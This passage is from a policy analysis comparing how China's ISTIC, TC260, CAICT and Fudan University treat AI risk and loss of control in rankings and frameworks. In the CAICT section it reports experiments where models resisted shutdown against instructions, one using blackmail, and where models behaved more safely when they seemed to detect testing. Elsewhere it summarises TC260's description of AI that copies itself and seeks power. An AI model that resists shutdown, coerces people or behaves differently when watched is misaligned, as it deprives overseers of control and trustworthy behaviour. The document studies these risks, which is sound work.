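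Li then makes six recommendations. The first, which bears most directly on control, is that researchers build more transparent models, because developers struggle to predict the limits of a system's behavior. The others are new laws, ethical guidelines for developers, safety certification, a national system of supervision, and international cooperation. Certification would involve strict testing, and supervision would continue after a product's release because a system that keeps learning may develop problems that early tests cannot find. None of the six is specific to superintelligence, and Li doesn't propose a point at which developers should stop.

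Searches found no later paper by Li on these subjects. The 2017 article shows that Li, who now presents ISTIC's findings, knows the argument about superintelligence and once took it seriously in print, in work the ministry funded. The article is not an ISTIC text, and it doesn't show what Li thinks today.

| Text | Ethics and fairness | Privacy and data | Industrial or supply-chain security | Misuse and cyberattack | Loss of control |
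|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 map | None reported | None reported | Gap with the United States, but not as a security problem | None reported | None reported |
| 2025 index | Shared capacity building between countries | None reported | Shortfalls in patents and investment, but not as a security problem | None reported | None reported |
| 2026 index | Gap between rich and developing countries | None reported | Weak high-performance computing, limits on power supply | 89 percent rise in AI-driven attacks | None reported |
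| Li Xiuquan (2017), not an ISTIC text | Machine decisions, racist chatbot | Profiling, cloud storage | None | Hacking, steering of opinion | Superintelligence |

### What a ranking can register

A report may discuss a risk in its commentary but leave it out of its scores. The 2026 index has 41 indicators, and 刘's article names about nine, including patents per person, high-impact models, activity in open-source projects, the stock of computing power and venture capital. None of the indicators it names measures safety. The article doesn't list them all, so one of the other thirty or so might measure it. For instance, an indicator for national AI laws would fit under "resources and environment".

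On the indicators 刘 names, though, a near doubling of AI-driven attacks in a year would not lower any country's score. Some scores could even rise, because a country gains on open-source activity when one of its developers releases a powerful model that anyone can download, whether or not criminals use it.

That is a reasonable design for an innovation index. The World Economic Forum observed in *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) that some AI indexes emphasize innovation and investment, while others emphasize ethics or governance. A high score is misleading when officials or journalists take it as a sign that a country is handling AI well in general.

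In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, a Chinese team under Zeng Yi, who researches AI ethics and safety, compares how 40 countries govern AI (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The index's 43 indicators draw on policy documents, research and each country's exposure to risk, and they track AI incidents, meaning cases in which a system caused or contributed to harm. A sudden rise in harm can therefore affect a country's result in this index, but not through any of the ISTIC indicators that 刘 names.

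Incident counts have their own problems, which are easy to see in a third Chinese index because its compilers published their method. In *全球人工智能治理指数*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Chen Zhimin, Gao Qiqi and colleagues (2026) score 40 economies on 37 indicators, including the number of AI incidents. They take the logarithm of the count, so a rise from 10 incidents to 100 affects the score as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000. They also reverse the scale, so that economies with fewer incidents score higher, and stretch it to run from 0 to 100.

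The incident indicator is one of three in the trustworthiness group, which is one of two groups under "responsibility", one of four equally weighted dimensions. It therefore makes up 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/24 of the total score. A country that moved from the worst incident record to the best would gain about 4.2 points out of 100. The United States leads China by 6.1 points in the Fudan index, 77.5 to 71.4, so even that gain would not close the gap.

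A low count may also mean that few people report incidents. Where companies keep failures secret or newspapers cannot write about them, a country looks safer than it is. China ranks first on trustworthiness in the Fudan group, but readers can't tell from the published scores how much of that is due to fewer failures and how much to less reporting.

The Fudan researchers acknowledge that the choice of indicators reflects a point of view. They argue that most international indexes favor technical capability partly because rich countries are strong in it. Their own index gives equal weight to sharing AI's benefits, a design they say fits China's ideas on governance. China does better in it than in ISTIC's index, where it trails the United States by almost 18 points. The two scales differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but the rankings give quite different impressions of where China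 stands.

Loss of control is even harder to rank countries on, because a country could have no recorded case and still be badly prepared for the first one. None of the 37 Fudan indicators measures it, although the report opens with the approach of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Zeng's team tried to measure preparation instead in the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which grew out of the AGILE project and has a separate pillar for "existential safety preemption", or efforts to prevent threats to humanity's survival. A summary by ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, reports a widespread lack of preparedness across the 40 countries. But the indicators under this pillar include government and industry "engagement", which a country can demonstrate by attending meetings.

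The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes more practical measures. Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and states that the result is not a ranking. One indicator covers a country's capacity to restrict what AI systems have permission to do and to control their deployment. Another covers whether organizations share near misses, events that almost caused harm. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for either.

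Outsiders can check such arrangements before anything goes wrong. A government that required developers to keep a working way to shut down their most autonomous systems would probably score higher on the first of these indicators. It would gain nothing on the ISTIC indicators that 刘 names, and it might lose points if the requirement delayed a new model.

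## How does ISTIC's treatment of risk compare with that of other Chinese institutions?

Several Chinese institutions with close government ties have written about loss of control over AI. The country's cybersecurity standards committee lists it as a risk and proposes emergency switches, and a think tank under the industry ministry describes experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown. Press accounts of ISTIC's reports contain nothing comparable.

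Some of that gap may come from comparing a full report with press accounts, since the think tank's passage on shutdown fills only about one of its report's 44 pages.

### What Chinese policy texts stressed up to 2024

In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026) measured what Chinese AI policy emphasized before most of these documents appeared. They searched the websites of the Party leadership, the State Council and several ministries for words such as "data", "algorithm", "computing power" and "ethics", and kept 42 closely related texts from January 2017 to April 2024, 37 of them from 2021 or later.

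They then went through the texts twice by hand and marked the issues each one covers, the groups it addresses and the kind of instrument it is. Of the 64 marks for issues, 35 (about 55 percent) went to data protection, 15 to algorithms, 12 to general governance and only 2 to computing power. Of the 42 texts, 22 were laws and regulations and 5 were statements of principle. Users of AI received 10 of the 115 marks for groups addressed.

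The study can't show how often officials mentioned loss of control, because it has no category for it. The coding is also coarse. Liu and Yang counted the 2021 *Ethical Norms* once under general governance and not at all under data protection, although privacy is one of the norms' six basic requirements. A single sentence on future "more advanced AI", like the one in the 2019 principles, would not show up in the figures. The search terms probably also raised the share of data protection.

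Still, if ISTIC's 2023 map of large models did not mention loss of control, the figures suggest that the omission was quite ordinary for its time. Such an omission is harder to call ordinary in reports published after September 2024, when the standards committee put loss of control on an official list.

### TC260's frameworks and guidelines

TC260, a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released on September 9, 2024, includes the usual commitments to a "people-centered approach", "AI for good" and agile governance. But it also lists 26 risks, half from the technology itself and half from its uses, and gives countermeasures for each.

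Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks, listed under "ethical risks". The entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The technical countermeasure is limited to efficient emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. These would do little about a model that had already copied itself to another computer. TC260 also proposed mandatory registration for systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but did not give the threshold.

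Framework 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, gave the risk of losing control of AI much more prominence. Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the drafters added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. They also wrote that nobody can rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might compete with humanity for control.

The safeguards are also more specific. According to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, people should make the final decision at critical stages, and extreme situations call for "circuit breakers and one-click control". *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University, says developers should also regularly test models for the risk of loss of control. SESEC, a European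 project that tracks Chinese standards, describes a new grading system with five levels, from low to extremely serious risk. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

Neither framework is binding, but Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expect China to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

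TC260 returned to human control in its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, released on May 19, 2026. *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes the principle that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". Under the guidelines, developers and operators should set up ways for humans to intervene at key stages, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. The guidelines are also non-binding, and they cover everyday harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

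### CAICT and the shutdown experiments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) resembles ISTIC more than TC260 does. It is a think tank under a ministry, in this case the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and it wants AI to spread through the economy. Most of CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, published in January 2026, is practical advice to companies on training data, testing, security and management, with examples from banks, hospitals and power companies.

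CAICT's researchers also list loss of control over technology (技术失控) as a possible systemic problem, and cite experiments on it. In tests by Palisade Research, a safety research group, OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow it. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to try to prevent its own shutdown in 84 percent of runs. Other researchers found that some models behave more safely when they seem to recognize that they are being tested.

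These were artificial situations with models from 2025, so the percentages don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. But they directly concern loss of control, unlike the cyberattack figure in coverage of ISTIC's 2026 index.

CAICT then describes ways to catch deceptive models. Testers can mislead a model about whether it is being trained, tested or deployed; hide a test of dangerous abilities inside a routine task; or monitor the model's written reasoning along with its answers. Near the end of the report, CAICT writes that future AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody can be sure it would act in humanity's core interests.

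### A loose association and a philosophical report

The China AI Safety and Development Association emerged in early 2025, and foreign observers often describe it as China's AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a "pivotal moment" for the country's governance of frontier AI. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* instead describes it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

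The association's statements are general. Its website says that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. The association's leading members are blunter. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and has called for attention to "existential risks". Those are Yao's personal views and don't commit the association's member institutions.

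At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the association also reissued, under its own name, company safety commitments that CAICT had organized. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was missing from the second round.

A Fudan University team goes furthest. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, written for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) poses a risk "of an existential nature". They say the usual classifications miss this by treating AI as a tool that improves step by step.

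Their remedy is a kind of contract between people and machines. Software would monitor the relationship for ethical conflicts, suspend any it could not resolve, and leave the final decision to people. This only works if the machine complies with the suspension, which a system beyond human control might not do.

### Does "controllable" already cover loss of control?

Wording, state priorities and a division of labor could each explain why ISTIC seems to say less about risk. Searches found no one who has applied these explanations to ISTIC, so all three are inferences from writing on Chinese AI policy in general.

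If the wording explanation is right, ISTIC's staff don't need to discuss loss of control because calling for "controllable" AI already rules it out. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, comes close to this reading of "controllable". Hong explained the new principle in Framework 2.0 as keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, and guarding against runaway risks that threaten human survival. Tsinghua CISS also notes that Chinese writers generally understand 失控, "loss of control", simply as the opposite of control.

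Matt Sheehan reads the official phrase differently. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, cites him as writing that the Party's calls for "controllable" AI have historically been mainly about national security and sovereign control over the technology. TC260's drafters also named loss of control separately in a principle that already called for controllable AI, apparently because they thought the older word was not enough.

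Even 失控 (loss of control) is not a precise term. Framework 2.0 also applies it to terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear or biological weapons, which is misuse. Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of 失控 for AI, so it proposed that the term apply when a system fails to operate according to human goals or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is very broad. It would cover a chatbot that invents a court case, even though its makers can still switch it off.

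The explanation that the wording "safe and controllable" carries a hidden warning is weaker for ISTIC, because the phrase appears in none of the dated ISTIC texts that searches found.

### Does development come first?

Sheehan and Singer hold that China currently gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions. If so, a state institute has good reason to write at length about innovation and keep its remarks on safety short and general. TC260's first framework supports this view, since one of its opening principles is to "prioritize the innovative development of AI".

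The history of another TC260 text is better evidence. In February 2024, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the committee published technical guidance that encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement, but specified no tests. By May the committee was turning the guidance into a national standard, which carries more authority, and the draft no longer mentioned those risks. CAICT writes that governments have moved from broad concerns toward risks that hold back industry.

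The occasion may have mattered too. Zhao presented the map of large models at the 2023 Zhongguancun Forum. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reports that the forum had six sessions focused on AI and none on safety or governance.

But safety has moved up the state's agenda since then. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and treated the subject as a matter of national and public security. TC260's January 2025 list of planned standards includes some on loss of control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control at the same conference where ISTIC launched its latest index. Sheehan and Singer themselves think Beijing may be starting to give real weight to what had been mostly symbolic language.

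The priority explanation also has a gap, because TC260 and CAICT work for the same state, under the same instruction to promote development, and still discuss loss of control. A general preference for development can therefore explain why ISTIC's texts are cautious, but not why they seem to cover loss of control less than CAICT's do.

### Do other bodies handle safety instead?

Under the division-of-labor explanation, ISTIC measures innovation while other institutions deal with safety. Outside surveys fit this explanation well. For *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, researchers searched English-language reports, Chinese search engines and Chinese government websites for institutions that do the work of an AI safety institute: technical research and testing, standards, or international cooperation. An institution needed close government ties and, if safety was only a small part of its work, more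 than one sign of activity. The survey's summary of all the institutions it identified includes CAICT, TC260 and several laboratories, but not ISTIC.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight founding institutions of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and ISTIC is not among them either. Concordia AI's review is weaker evidence because it covers the publications of only one government think tank, CAICT. These absences suggest that ISTIC was not a visible part of China's AI safety work by early 2025, but they do not show that anyone told ISTIC to avoid the subject or that its staff never worked on it.

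ISTIC's parent ministry does support safety research elsewhere. It helps fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests models and co-hosted a 2024 meeting where Chinese and foreign scientists discussed catastrophic risks. Ministry officials could reasonably look to ISTIC for rankings and to the academy for safety research.

But the boundaries are not strict. CAICT promotes the AI industry, tests models and writes about superintelligence. The association's members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute that focuses mainly on industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes agencies with overlapping mandates in both China and the United States. The expert committee that called for research on "more advanced AI" in 2019 belonged to the same official AI program as the ministry center that Zhao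 headed.

How a document treats risk seems to depend more on what kind of document it is than on which institution produced it. At Fudan, one team wrote a whole report on superintelligence in 2026, while the university's governance index included no indicator for loss of control. Loss of control suits an essay or a risk framework better than a table of scores, which could explain why ISTIC's indicators and much of its press coverage leave it out. This explains less well why it is missing from the 2026 index report's discussion of governance, which already raised the rapid growth of frontier models and could have included a sentence on whether people will be able to control them.
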